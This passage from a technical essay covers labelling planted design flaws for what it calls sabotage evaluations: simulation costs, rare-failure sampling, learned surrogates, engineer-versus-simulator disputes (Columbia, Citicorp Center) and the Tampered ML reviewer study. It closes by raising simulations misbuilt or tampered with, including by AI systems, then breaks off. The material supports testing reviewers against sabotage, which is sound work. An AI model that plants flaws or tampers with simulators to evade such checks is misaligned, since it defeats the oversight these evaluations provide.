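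If the simulated margin alone determines a planted flaw's label, the model's influence is as high as it can be. The consequences are milder than in medicine because one wrong label shifts a detection rate only slightly, but an error that affects a whole class of flaws could make an unsafe reviewer look reliable. Credibility under V&V 40 also depends on how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. Measurements on clean brackets would be good evidence for labelling a bracket that is slightly too thin, but poor evidence for labelling a cracked one.

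## What does it cost to simulate every flawed design?

Labelling one flaw takes at least two runs, because the but-for test compares the flawed design with its clean twin. Each load case needs its own pair of runs, finer meshes repeat them at a higher price, and designs that vary from one specimen to the next need many random samples. The total is

cost = designs × load cases × random samples × cost per sample,

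where the last factor adds up the runs on every mesh. A set of 300 pairs under four load cases therefore makes 600 × 4 = 2,400 cases, even without refinement or random sampling. Flaws planted in the same original design can share a clean twin. If the 300 flaws came from 30 original designs, the evaluator would need only 330 designs and 1,320 cases.

Published simulations differ in computing time per run by a factor of almost a billion. *Multilevel Monte Carlo Simulations of Composite Structures with Uncertain Manufacturing Defects* (Dodwell, Kynaston and colleagues, 2019) needed about 0.24 seconds on average to check whether a composite wing panel would buckle. *HOLMES* (Xing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows 5.25 seconds for each SPICE run of a memory circuit. *DrivAerML* (Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues, 2024) used a hybrid of RANS and large-eddy simulation to simulate the air flow around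 500 variants of a car. A typical run took about 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores, or 61,440 core-hours.

| Simulation | One run | 2,400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Buckling of a composite panel | 0.24 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Memory circuit in SPICE | 5.25 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| Air flow around a car, hybrid method | 61,440 core-hours | 147 million core-hours |

An evaluator could simulate every panel or circuit. The car simulations, however, would occupy 100,000 cores for two months and cost about $4.4 million at an assumed 3 cents per core-hour. RANS alone takes only a few hours per car, but Ashton and colleagues think it does not reliably match measurements where the flow separates on a large scale.

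### Why finer meshes cost so much

Halving the element size in a three-dimensional model doubles the number of elements in each direction, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many. The effect on computing time depends on the solution method. An *explicit* method follows the part through many short time steps, each shorter than the time a stress wave takes to cross the smallest element. Halving the element size also halves the step, so the program needs twice as many steps and does 16 times as much work. An *implicit* method solves for all the unknowns together. According to the software manual page *Cost of mesh refinement in implicit and explicit analyses*, its computing time is often roughly proportional to the square of the number of unknowns, so 8 times as many unknowns would take about 64 times as long.

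These factors are only a guide. Dodwell and colleagues used a two-dimensional model of the wing panel, so halving the element size gave four times as many unknowns and required only about five times as much computation.

Suppose an evaluator uses an explicit method on three meshes, each with elements half the size of the previous one, so that a run takes 1, 16 or 256 units of compute. Running all 2,400 cases on all three meshes takes 2,400 × 273 = 655,200 units. The finest mesh accounts for 94% of that.

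### Settling the easy cases first

Most of these fine-mesh runs are unnecessary if many designs pass or fail by a wide margin. The evaluator could run every case on the coarse mesh, the 30% closest to the pass/fail limit on the medium mesh, and the closest 10% on the fine mesh.

| Mesh | Cases | Units per run | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Medium | 720 | 16 | 11,520 |
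| Fine | 240 | 256 | 61,440 |
| All | | | 75,360 |

This is about 12% of the full cost. It is safe only if the evaluator knows how large the coarse model's error can be, and settles a case early only when its margin lies outside that error band. The evaluator should derive the percentages from the band, because fixing them in advance to suit the budget may mean settling cases for which the coarse mesh is not accurate enough.

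*A multilevel Monte Carlo method for computing failure probabilities* (Elfverson, Hellman and Målqvist, 2014) formally states that a result is accurate enough when its error is smaller than its distance from the critical value. Dodwell and colleagues estimate the error from the change between two meshes, much as Richardson extrapolation does. For the 8 mm bracket, 2 mm elements gave a stress of 228 MPa, with an estimated remaining error of about 6 MPa. The yield strength of 250 MPa is 22 MPa away, so the stress would stay below it on a finer mesh. If the limit were 230 MPa, only 2 MPa away, the evaluator would need a finer mesh. The 1 mm mesh gives 232.5 MPa with about 1.5 MPa of error remaining, which is enough to establish that the stress exceeds that limit.

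This check needs at least two meshes for every case. Running all 2,400 cases on the coarse and medium meshes and 10% of them on the fine mesh takes 102,240 units, or 16% of the full amount. To settle cases from the coarse mesh alone, the evaluator needs an error band from another source, such as a random sample of cases run on all three meshes. The sample has to include flawed designs, because a flaw can increase the discretisation error. A perfectly sharp corner has no error band, because the stress there never converges.

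The saving also shrinks if the flaws are subtle, because more cases then lie close to the limit. If 70% of the cases run on the medium mesh and half on the fine one, the total rises to 336,480 units, or 51%. If the evaluator relies on errors cancelling between twins, both twins must move to the finer mesh together. A case stays undecided if it remains inside the error band on the finest mesh or if its other errors are too large.

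In favourable conditions, the savings in computing time can be far greater. Dodwell and colleagues estimated that the wing panel would buckle below 268 kilonewtons in about 1 in 155 cases when the angles of its eight layers varied randomly by a few degrees. Their most precise estimate took 4.4 hours on 1,024 processors, and they calculated that running every sample on the finest mesh would have taken 218 days. In the part of the calculation that corrected the coarse results, only 8,348 of 119 million samples needed the finest mesh.

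In that problem, the computed buckling load only falls as the mesh gets finer. A panel that fails on a coarse mesh would also fail on a fine one, so an evaluator would need to recheck only the panels that pass.

### The price of a rare failure

Random variation multiplies the cost again. Suppose a design fails with probability p, and the evaluator simulates N random specimens and counts the failures. The estimated probability has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). If p is small, dividing by p gives a relative error of about c = 1/√(pN), so

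N ≈ 1/(p c²).

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% therefore takes 1/(0.0001 × 0.01) = 1 million runs. At 5.25 seconds per run, simulating one circuit under one load case takes 61 days of computing, and simulating 300 pairs of circuits takes about 100 years.

A label usually requires much less precision than this, because the evaluator only needs to know whether the failure rate is above or below a limit, such as the share of mismatched amplifiers that a specification allows. If the limit is 1% and 300 runs produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, because a circuit that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). For a limit of 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 runs without a failure are enough. But a clean twin whose failure rate is just below the limit will usually fail in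 some runs, and the evaluator will then need more of them.

Random sampling can also combine coarse and fine meshes. *Multilevel Monte Carlo* estimates the average result from many coarse runs, then corrects it by the average difference between coarse and fine results for a few specimens simulated on both meshes. The correction needs few samples because the two results for each specimen are similar. Dodwell and colleagues used this method to estimate the average compressive strength of a composite with wavy fibres, taking 240,427 samples on the coarsest mesh but only 283 on the finest. This cut the computing time from 28 hours to under two.

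### Aiming the samples at failure

In *importance sampling*, the evaluator deliberately simulates specimens that are likely to fail, then corrects for that choice. If a specimen x has true probability density p(x) and the evaluator samples it with density q(x), its failure counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one.

Suppose a circuit fails when one normally distributed property is more than 3.72 standard deviations above its average, which happens in about one in 10,000 specimens. The evaluator could sample from a normal distribution centred on that threshold instead of the average, so that half the runs fail. About 420 runs then give a relative error of 10%, whereas ordinary sampling needs a million.

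That example has one variable, and the evaluator already knows where failure begins. A real memory array can have over a thousand variables, and the evaluator has to find the combinations that cause failure, so the reported reductions in simulation runs are smaller. *OpenACM* (2026) reports 4,260 runs instead of 41,500 for a memory circuit, a 9.7-fold reduction, and about an 18-fold reduction for a smaller one. *OpenYield* (2025), a set of tools for testing such methods, claims a 100-fold reduction when a single type of failure dominates.

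*Subset simulation* estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. The evaluator runs perhaps 1,000 random specimens, keeps the 100 with the smallest margins, and makes small random changes to these to generate 900 more. The largest margin among the 100 is the cutoff, and the evaluator rejects any change that takes a specimen back above it. The evaluator then sets the next cutoff the same way from the resulting 1,000 specimens, and repeats the process until enough specimens fail. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 takes four stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. By the formula in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), this requires 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs.

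The method is most useful for extremely rare failures. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) applies it to a failure with a probability of about 1.3 in 10 billion, using around 30,000 samples per estimate. The average of 100 estimates was close to the true value, but the relative error of a single estimate was 74%, so one estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Ordinary sampling would need about 14 billion runs to be as accurate as a single estimate. A 74% error is acceptable if the limit on failure probability is one in a million, but a limit of one in 5 billion is too close to the true value for one estimate to show reliably whether the design meets it.

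A third approach trains a fast statistical model on the runs completed so far and uses it to choose the next ones. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) surveys and compares such methods, which often choose the specimen where the model's prediction of whether the margin is positive is least certain. Xing and colleagues instead use TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, to find the specimens most likely to fail, and then apply importance sampling around them. On five memory arrays with 108 to 1,152 variables, their method needed 1,700 to 13,000 runs, compared with 61,000 to 100,000 for ordinary sampling. For an array with 576 variables, it cut the total time from about six days to seven and a half hours.

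Its estimates were within 5.9% of those from ordinary sampling. The largest difference came from the array with the rarest failures, where about 263 of 100,000 ordinary runs failed. The ordinary sampling estimate for that array has a standard error of about 6%, so the difference is hard to interpret. Failure rates ranged from 0.26% to 3.6%, so the tests provide little evidence about failures as rare as 1 in 10,000.

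A shortcut can produce a wrong label. On the array with 756 variables, one rival method estimated a failure rate of about 0.001% after 19,183 runs, but the true rate was about 0.88%. The estimate had stopped changing, the usual sign that a method has finished. If the specification allowed 0.1%, an evaluator using this method would have passed an array that fails almost nine times as often as permitted.

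Planted flaws make this mistake more likely. Xing and colleagues assume that one region of the variables accounts for most failures, but a flaw may create a second region. If the evaluator finds the clean twin's failure region and reuses it for the flawed design, the samples may miss the new failures. Each twin therefore needs its own search, plus some ordinary random samples in case the search misses a failure region.

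### Learned surrogates

A learned *surrogate* is a machine-learning model that predicts a simulator's output directly from the design. Once trained, it can predict the flow around a car in seconds or less, but its training examples have to come from the simulator. The 500 DrivAerML simulations took about 61,440 core-hours each, or roughly 31 million core-hours in total.

In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested five surrogates trained on 436 of these simulations. They measured the error in surface pressure relative to the size of the pressure, so a model that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 1. They then tested the surrogates on four other collections of vehicles and simplified car bodies, before and after further training on ten simulations from each collection.

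| Surrogate | Error on DrivAerML cars | Error on other collections | After ten new simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoTransolver | 0.037 | 0.74 to 1.27 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| Transolver | 0.042 | 0.73 to 1.04 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| DoMINO | 0.186 | 0.69 to 1.52 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| GINO | 0.268 | 0.58 to 1.04 | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 0.278 | 0.90 to 2.04 | 0.12 to 0.32 |

On unfamiliar vehicles, 9 of the 20 results were worse than predicting zero everywhere. Training on ten new simulations helped considerably but made the surrogates worse on the original cars. Transolver's error on those cars rose from 0.042 to 0.350 after training on one of the other collections. Nerrise and colleagues reduced that error to 0.096 by mixing old simulations into the new training, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new vehicles.

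A surrogate can also predict pressures accurately and still give the wrong verdict. On a set of sport utility vehicles, starting from the pretrained DoMINO model gave lower errors in pressure and surface friction than training the same model from scratch, but nearly tripled the error in drag. If the failure criterion is a drag limit, the evaluator has to test the surrogate on drag.

According to *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), Mercedes-Benz estimates that cutting a car's drag coefficient by 0.01 extends an electric car's long-distance range by about 2.5%. A flaw that added 0.01 would presumably shorten the range by a similar amount. For a car with a drag coefficient of 0.25, that flaw would increase drag by 4%. With the mixed training, GeoTransolver's drag error, combined across the original cars and each new collection, was between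 1.3% and 4.0%. An error of that size could hide the flaw unless most of it cancelled between the twins.

### Surrogates and flawed designs

The tests by Nerrise and colleagues do not show how well surrogates handle planted flaws. Their collections differ in simulation method, scale and air speed as well as shape, so the large errors may overstate how hard it is to predict the effect of a small change to a familiar car. They also found that earlier training did not reliably help more when the shapes were similar.

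*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to this problem because it varies the design within a single type of simulation. It provides 512 to 5,000 simulations for each of four tasks, one of which is predicting the stress in an electric motor's rotor at the speed where it would burst. Each surrogate is trained on one range of a key dimension or operating condition and tested on another. Setinek and colleagues report that surrogates often become much less accurate outside their training range. The same difficulty would arise if a flaw made a rotor thinner than any in the training set.

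Some flaws differ in kind from the variations in a surrogate's training data. Ashton and colleagues created their 500 cars by varying 16 features of the body within limits that excluded unrealistic shapes, so a surrogate trained on those cars would not learn the effect of a loose panel or a missing bracket. A surrogate trained without such defects may predict nearly the same flow for both twins, and the flaw would then be labeled inert. Neither Nerrise and colleagues nor Setinek and colleagues planted flaws, so it remains unclear how often this would happen.

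An evaluator can check the surrogate's inert labels by simulating a random sample of the pairs that received them. If 59 such pairs all prove inert, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of these labels are wrong. Simulating both twins in each pair under four load cases takes 472 simulations, about 20% of the original 2,400. Checking the surrogate's predictions can therefore take far more computing time than making them. If the check reveals mistakes, the evaluator can still use the surrogate to help decide which cases to simulate first.

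Claims about speed need similar care. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids and claimed to outperform a standard method. They judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline, such as a conventional solver that was slower than necessary for the accuracy required. They also found that researchers underreport negative results. The 79% figure covers only papers available by 2024, not research from 2025 and 2026.

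A stronger baseline can still change the conclusion in newer work. When Nerrise and colleagues compared further training of a pretrained surrogate with training the same model from scratch on the same ten simulations, the pretrained surrogate had the lower error in only 17 of 40 comparisons. For labelling flaws, the relevant baseline is the conventional simulation that needs the least computation to settle the case. A surrogate that takes one second is far faster than a 40-hour simulation, but its advantage is much smaller if a coarse mesh gives the same label in a few minutes with a known error band.

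## What should be done when engineers disagree with the simulator?

When a simulation labels a planted flaw inert but an experienced engineer expects the design to fail, the right response depends on the reason for the disagreement. An evaluator who always accepts the simulation's label will carry its modelling mistakes into the results, but there is little point in simulating the design if the engineer always overrules it. The steel bracket can illustrate five possible reasons for the disagreement.

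| Reason | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different failure criterion | The simulation uses yield, but the engineer applies the design code's safety factor of 1.5 to the 8 mm plate | Compare the margins under both criteria |
| Missing load case | The simulation covers 500 N, but the engineer expects people to lean on the bracket | Read the specification, then run the extra load |
| Modelling mistake | Someone entered the load as 50 N | Check the inputs and repeat the calculation by hand |
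| Real behaviour that the model lacks | The engineer knows that this steel becomes brittle below freezing | Use a model that includes brittleness, or test the steel in the cold |
| Wrong intuition | The engineer expects a thinner plate to yield sooner, even when a neighbouring part forces the tip down by a fixed distance | Ask for the reasoning and work through the case by hand |

Engineers can still disagree about how to define failure even after a physical test. In a prediction contest at TU Delft in the Netherlands, a concrete beam reached a peak load and then lost much of its strength when an internal joint cracked. It then carried increasing loads before it finally failed. The beam had two peak loads, and the right answer depended on which one counted as failure.

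The main reason to trust the simulation is that other people can inspect it. Its assumptions are in a file, it treats both twins alike, and anyone can change one input and run it again. An engineer's intuition comes from the designs they have seen, which may not include anything like the flawed one.

The main reason to trust the engineer is that a simulation can find only the kinds of failure it models, and gives no warning about the rest. An engineer who has seen similar brackets crack at a weld has evidence of a failure that a model without the weld cannot predict.

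### Columbia and the Crater program

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers used a Boeing program called Crater to estimate the damage to the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. The program predicted damage that some analysts thought could have exposed parts of the aluminium shell during re-entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*.

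The engineers discounted this result. They told NASA that Crater was "designed to be conservative" and often predicted damage where live tests had shown none. The foam was also far larger than any in Crater's test data. A slide from their briefing gives its volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The accident board concluded that the engineers had used the Crater program inappropriately and then disregarded its result, according to Nextgov's *Board blasts shuttle analysis* (2003). In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the board also judged Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for evaluating debris damage, and concluded that the foam had critically damaged the wing's leading edge, which was made of carbon panels rather than tiles. Sally Ride, a member of the board, said there had been very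 little discussion of these panels during the flight, according to a transcript on SpaceRef.

On 7 July 2003, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at one of the panels at 237 metres a second. The journalist Warwick reported that it made a hole about 400 mm across, which surprised the testers because an earlier shot had only cracked a panel. The test showed that foam could break the wing, but not that Crater's prediction about the tiles was right.

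The engineers had good reasons to distrust Crater, but those reasons did not show that the shuttle was safe. A prediction so far outside a program's tested range is weak evidence in either direction. In a sabotage evaluation, the right label would have been "undecided", and the next step would have been to look for better evidence. Engineers and managers did ask for pictures of the wing in orbit. Spaceflight Now describes three requests and says the board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

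Past experience also made the foam seem less dangerous than it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had hit the shuttle on every flight and that people had come to see this as a maintenance problem. But 112 earlier flights without a loss from debris are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate as high as 2.6% per flight. Foam was known to have come off the same part of the tank on only six earlier flights, and six safe returns are compatible with a loss rate as high as 39%.

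### Citicorp Center and diagonal winds

In New York, an engineer overruled the original analysis of a skyscraper because it had left out a load case. The 59-storey Citicorp Center, completed in 1977, stands on columns at the middle of its four sides instead of at the corners. The city's building code required its designers to consider only winds blowing straight at a face. In 1978, a student, Diane Hartley, asked about winds that strike a corner. The chief engineer, William LeMessurier, looked again at the wind-tunnel results and concluded that such winds made the tower unsafe. Workers secretly strengthened its diagonal braces at night, according to *Blown Away*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

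Park, Duthinh and colleagues at NIST later simulated a similar tower in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (2019). They calculated its response from moment to moment, using pressures that another laboratory had recorded 1,000 times a second on a wind-tunnel model. They measured safety with a demand-to-capacity index, which reaches 1 at the design limit.

| Result | Wind at a face | Wind at a corner |
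|---|---|---|
| Peak overturning moment (billion newton metres) | 6.58 | 4.35 |
| Largest force in a leg (million newtons) | 104 | 73.7 |
| Highest index in a diagonal brace | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Highest index in any member studied | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Corner winds were therefore less demanding than face winds. LeMessurier had reached a different conclusion. After seeing the original wind-tunnel data, Duthinh, a member of the team, offered an explanation in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*: LeMessurier appears to have treated a corner wind as two steady face winds acting together at full strength, which doubles the force in some braces and cancels it in others.

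Real wind loads fluctuate, and their peaks along and across the wind rarely coincide. In the NIST results for a face wind, the overturning moment peaked at 5.35 along the wind and 6.01 across it. Assuming that these peaks coincide gives a combined moment of √(5.35² + 6.01²) = 8.05, which overestimates the actual peak of 6.58 by 22%.

NIST claims only that if the designers had made the tower safe for face winds, it was also safe for corner winds and the strengthening was unnecessary. This does not show that the tower was safe in 1978. Park and colleagues lacked complete blueprints, so they chose the sizes of the steel members themselves and adjusted them until the design was adequate. Their indices for face winds therefore can't establish whether the real building was strong enough. They also studied the members rather than the joints between them, which were LeMessurier's main concern. According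 to Engineers Ireland, some of his close collaborators said the building had more defects than the published story revealed.

The comparison between the two wind directions is more reliable, because most errors in the model would affect both. The simulated tower stood in open terrain, which left some doubt. But the original wind-tunnel tests included buildings within 610 metres, and Duthinh reports that those tests also gave higher overturning moments for face winds.

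LeMessurier was right that the design analysis had omitted a load case, but he probably overestimated its effect. His decision to strengthen the tower may still have been reasonable, since a collapse would have been far worse than an unnecessary repair. But an evaluator who labels a flaw harmful just to be safe protects no one and makes the detection rate less accurate. When an engineer raises an objection like LeMessurier's, the evaluator should add the omitted load case to the simulation and label the flaw according to the result.

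### A slab that most experts overestimated

In 2015, engineers at the University of Toronto tested a concrete strip representing a slice of a slab 4 metres thick. It spanned 19 metres between supports, and a 12-metre stretch had no steel reinforcement against shear, the kind of loading that opens diagonal cracks. Before the test, they invited academics and practising engineers to predict the load at which this stretch would fail.

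The slab failed at 685 kilonewtons (kN). *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports that half of the 66 predicted failure loads were 1.5 to 5.5 times the actual one. The predictions ranged from 250 to 3,773 kN (Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues, *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics*). If the slab had been required to carry 1,000 kN, at least half the entrants would have passed it. A majority vote therefore doesn't protect against a mistake that many experts make.

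Design codes disagreed just as badly. The Canadian building code and a US highway standard predicted 675 kN, while the 2014 code of the American Concrete Institute predicted 2,615 kN. Its shear rule dated from 1963 and came from specimens with an average effective depth of only 340 mm. Thick slabs develop wider cracks than thin ones, and a wide crack transmits less shear because the rough faces no longer interlock. Collins and colleagues use the formula

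v = 0.18√f / (0.31 + 24w/(a + 16)),

where v is the greatest shear stress that a crack can transmit and f is the concrete's compressive strength, both in MPa. The crack width w and the largest stone size a are in millimetres. For the slab's concrete, a 0.2 mm crack can transmit about 2.5 MPa and a 4 mm crack only 0.34 MPa. The slab needed 0.40 MPa where the failure began, so it could not tolerate cracks wider than about 3.3 mm there.

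The organisers had an interest in the outcome because Collins helped develop the theory behind this formula. But the theory dates from 1986, according to the University of Toronto's *Shear brilliance*, so nobody adjusted it to fit this test. The American Concrete Institute added an allowance for thickness to its code in 2019.

Cervenka and colleagues predicted 745 kN with a finite-element model, only 9% too high, and say the organisers chose their entry as the overall winner. They then repeated the simulation with other meshes and element types and got results from 603 to 906 kN. When they let the concrete's strength vary randomly from place to place, 32 runs gave between 544 and 907 kN. Other reasonable modelling choices could therefore have produced a much worse entry.

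Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023), in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, go further and call such contests "in essence, a lottery". Most of their evidence comes from a similar contest with 59 participants at the University of California, Berkeley. The organisers supplied the concrete's specified compressive strength but not its tensile strength or fracture energy. Xu and colleagues ran the same finite-element model with three realistic combinations of the missing values and got 511, 673 and 884 kN. The first was within 4% of the measured load and the last was 79% too high.

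The winner at Berkeley was within 2.7%. Xu and colleagues estimate that an entrant with so little information had about a 0.9% chance of coming that close. If 59 people each had that chance independently, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them succeeded. So the winning entry is not good evidence of a superior method. (Xu and colleagues include Zdeněk Bažant, who co-developed the type of model they defend. They also write that the Toronto winner did not use fracture mechanics, which conflicts with Cervenka and colleagues' account.)

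However, luck doesn't explain the overestimates in Toronto well. In a group of earlier tests on beams like the one at Berkeley, measured strengths had a standard deviation of about 22%. Random variation of that size would not make half the entries at least 50% too high. Many entrants probably relied on rules or experience from much thinner slabs.

### Experts who see the answer

The best recent evidence on how experts judge planted flaws comes from machine learning rather than engineering. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published papers and used a language model to plant one methodological flaw in a copy of each. For example, a flawed copy might tune a method on the data later used to test it. A typical edit changed 2% of the text.

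People with graduate training in machine learning then checked 210 pairs. Each reviewer first saw both versions, in random order and with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one. The reviewer then learned which version contained the flaw and what it was, and judged whether it was real and consequential.

| Choice before the flaw was revealed | Pairs | Judged valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
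|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| Flawed version | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 210 | 166 | 27 | 17 |

The reviewers accepted 79% of the flaws. The sample overrepresented pairs that the best AI models had failed on. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the 1,858 pairs in the full benchmark are valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 91%.

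Before learning the answer, the reviewers had chosen the original in only 59% of the pairs. In 52 of the 166 pairs that they later accepted, they had first preferred the flawed version or found the comparison unclear. The study cannot show whether they recognised a real flaw once someone pointed it out or deferred to the answer they were shown. The accepted share falls from 79% to 54% if it includes only flaws that reviewers had also identified before seeing the answer.

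To measure deference, researchers could show reviewers a few false answers, such as a description of a flaw in a change known to be harmless, and explain the deception afterwards. If reviewers accept many of these, their agreement with the true answers is weaker evidence.

Only one person checked each pair, so the rate of agreement between experts is unknown. When reviewers rejected a flaw, they often agreed that the design had changed but saw the new version as a reasonable alternative, or thought the effect depended on something the description left out. Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge that some choices cannot be settled on paper and may require running both experiments.

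An expert's label can therefore establish that a qualified person, given the design and an explanation, considers the flaw serious, but not that the flaw would change the result. Using AI judges does not remove this problem. The AI model Opus 5 identified the original in both presentation orders for 77.9% of pairs. When it scored each version separately, it gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of a sample of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The models sometimes preferred flawed designs because these looked more specific or conventional.

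### Asking experts for numbers

*Structured expert elicitation* is a set of methods for making expert judgments easier to compare and check. The organiser separately asks several experts the same precise question, such as "At what load will this bracket first yield?", and each gives a best estimate and a range. In many versions, the experts then read each other's reasons without names attached and may revise their answers. This reduces the influence of the most senior or confident expert.

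The organiser can also score the experts on questions with known answers. In a widely used method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert gives three values for each quantity. The expert should believe that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the four resulting intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the actual proportions are sᵢ and the expected ones are pᵢ, the mismatch over N questions is

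2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

Suppose two experts each answer 20 such questions. For the first, the four intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values, so the mismatch is zero. For the second, each interval contains 5, so half of the true values lie outside the expert's range and the mismatch is 20.4. If the expert's ranges were accurate, a mismatch that large would happen by chance about once in 7,000 such tests. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts with a small mismatch and, among those, to experts who give narrow ranges.

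When the outcome is pass or fail, each expert can state a probability of failure. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for failure and 0 for survival. An expert who says 90% scores 0.01 if the design fails and 0.81 if it survives. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Scoring experts reliably takes many known cases. Suppose one expert is right 80% of the time and another 60%. On a single known case, the weaker expert has a 68% chance of doing at least as well as the stronger one. That chance falls to about 11% with 20 cases and about 2% with 50. The known cases also need to resemble the disputed ones. For example, a good record on thin slabs would have been poor evidence that an expert could predict the behavior of the slab in Toronto.

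### How much should an objection count?

An engineer's prediction can change the estimated probability of failure if the engineer's record is known. For the 8 mm bracket, the simulation and its error estimates gave a 28% chance of yielding. Suppose an engineer correctly recognises 80% of the designs that fail and 80% of those that survive, and predicts that this one will fail. The odds of failure rise fourfold, from 0.28/0.72 to 1.56, which is a probability of 61%. If a label may have at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the case remains undecided.

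The calculated chance that the 6 mm bracket would yield was 99.99%, assuming that nobody made a mistake in setting up the simulation. If that assumption were certain, an engineer's objection would barely change this figure. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance of such a mistake, in which case the bracket is as likely to survive as to yield. The chance of yielding is then 99.0%. If one engineer with the same record predicts that the bracket will survive, it falls to 96%. If a second independently predicts the same, it falls to 86%, and the label changes from harmful to undecided.

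This calculation is unreliable if its inputs are wrong. Two engineers who learned the same outdated rule do not make independent judgments, and the 2% is a guess unless the evaluator has counted mistakes in similar simulations. The calculation is most useful for deciding which objections to investigate further.

### Settling a dispute

These cases suggest a six-step procedure. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole on engineering flaws, and the evidence for the individual steps varies.

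1. Record the engineer's verdict, probability and reason before showing the simulated result. Tampered ML supports this step, because the reviewers' blind choices contained information that their final verdicts would have hidden. They later accepted 93% of the flaws when they had chosen the original blind, but only 63% when they had chosen the flawed version. Whoever gives the verdict should not be one of the reviewers whose detection rate the evaluation measures.

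2. Check that both sides are using the same criterion and load cases. The specification settles this part of the dispute, preferably one written before anyone planted the flaw. Suppose an engineer objects to the inert label for the 9 mm bracket because people will lean on it. A load of 600 N would raise its stress to 222 MPa and its chance of yielding to about 14%. If the specification includes that load, the label becomes undecided. If not, the flaw is still inert, although the objection may be a good reason to improve the specification for future tests.

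3. Check the setup for mistakes, then rerun both twins with the disputed assumption changed. The evidence for this step is good. At Berkeley, changing only the unmeasured properties of the concrete moved the predicted load by 73%, so the obvious next step would have been to measure them. If the label stays the same across the whole range of values that either side considers plausible, that assumption does not matter. Otherwise, a rerun shows what to investigate but not who is right.

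4. Use a second model that treats the disputed physics differently, built by people who have not seen the first result. The evidence here is mixed. Two wind-engineering laboratories estimated the response of the World Trade Center towers, and their results differed by almost 40%, according to Fritz, Sadek and Simiu, in *Wind Speeds for the Estimation of World Trade Center Towers' Response*. A difference of that size is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may share a mistake. The evaluator should also choose the second model in advance, to avoid picking one that supports a preferred answer.

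5. Test the part physically if the budget allows. This gives the strongest evidence, provided that the test reproduces the disputed conditions. In Toronto, the engineers also broke a slab strip 300 mm deep made from the same concrete. It failed at about 95 kN, an average shear stress of roughly 1.0 MPa, compared with 0.36 MPa for the thick slab. Anyone who had tested only the small strip and scaled up its strength would have overestimated the large one almost threefold. But the full-size specimen weighed 48 tonnes, and loading it to failure took three days. One specimen may not be enough either, since one shot of foam cracked a shuttle panel and another made a large hole.

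6. If the dispute remains, label the flaw undecided and record both arguments. No study shows that this produces better scores than letting a senior engineer decide, but it avoids presenting a guess as a fact.

The evaluator should apply the same checks to a random sample of undisputed labels. Otherwise, mistakes that the engineer and the simulation share will stay in the results. For example, an engineer who relied on the 2014 code for the slab and a program that used the same code would have given the same wrong answer.

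Evaluators should also keep undecided flaws in the published results, because leaving them out can hide many of the subtle ones. Suppose 50 flaws are harmful and 15 are undecided, and reviewers catch 40 of the harmful flaws and 3 of the undecided ones. The detection rate for flaws known to be harmful is 80%. If the 12 undecided flaws that reviewers missed were harmful and the 3 they caught were not, the true rate would be 40/62, or 65%. In the opposite case, it would be 43/53, or 81%. If a decision depends on where the rate falls in that range, it is worth running more tests to resolve the disputes.

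## How can a simulation be misbuilt, exploited or tampered with?

An engineer who suspects a modelling mistake can open the input file and look for it. The mistake is harder to find if an AI system wrote hundreds of models, if a search program chose the design because the simulator misjudged it, or if someone altered the simulator itself. In each case, the simulation can finish normally and return a plausible margin with the wrong sign.

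### Models that run but are wrong

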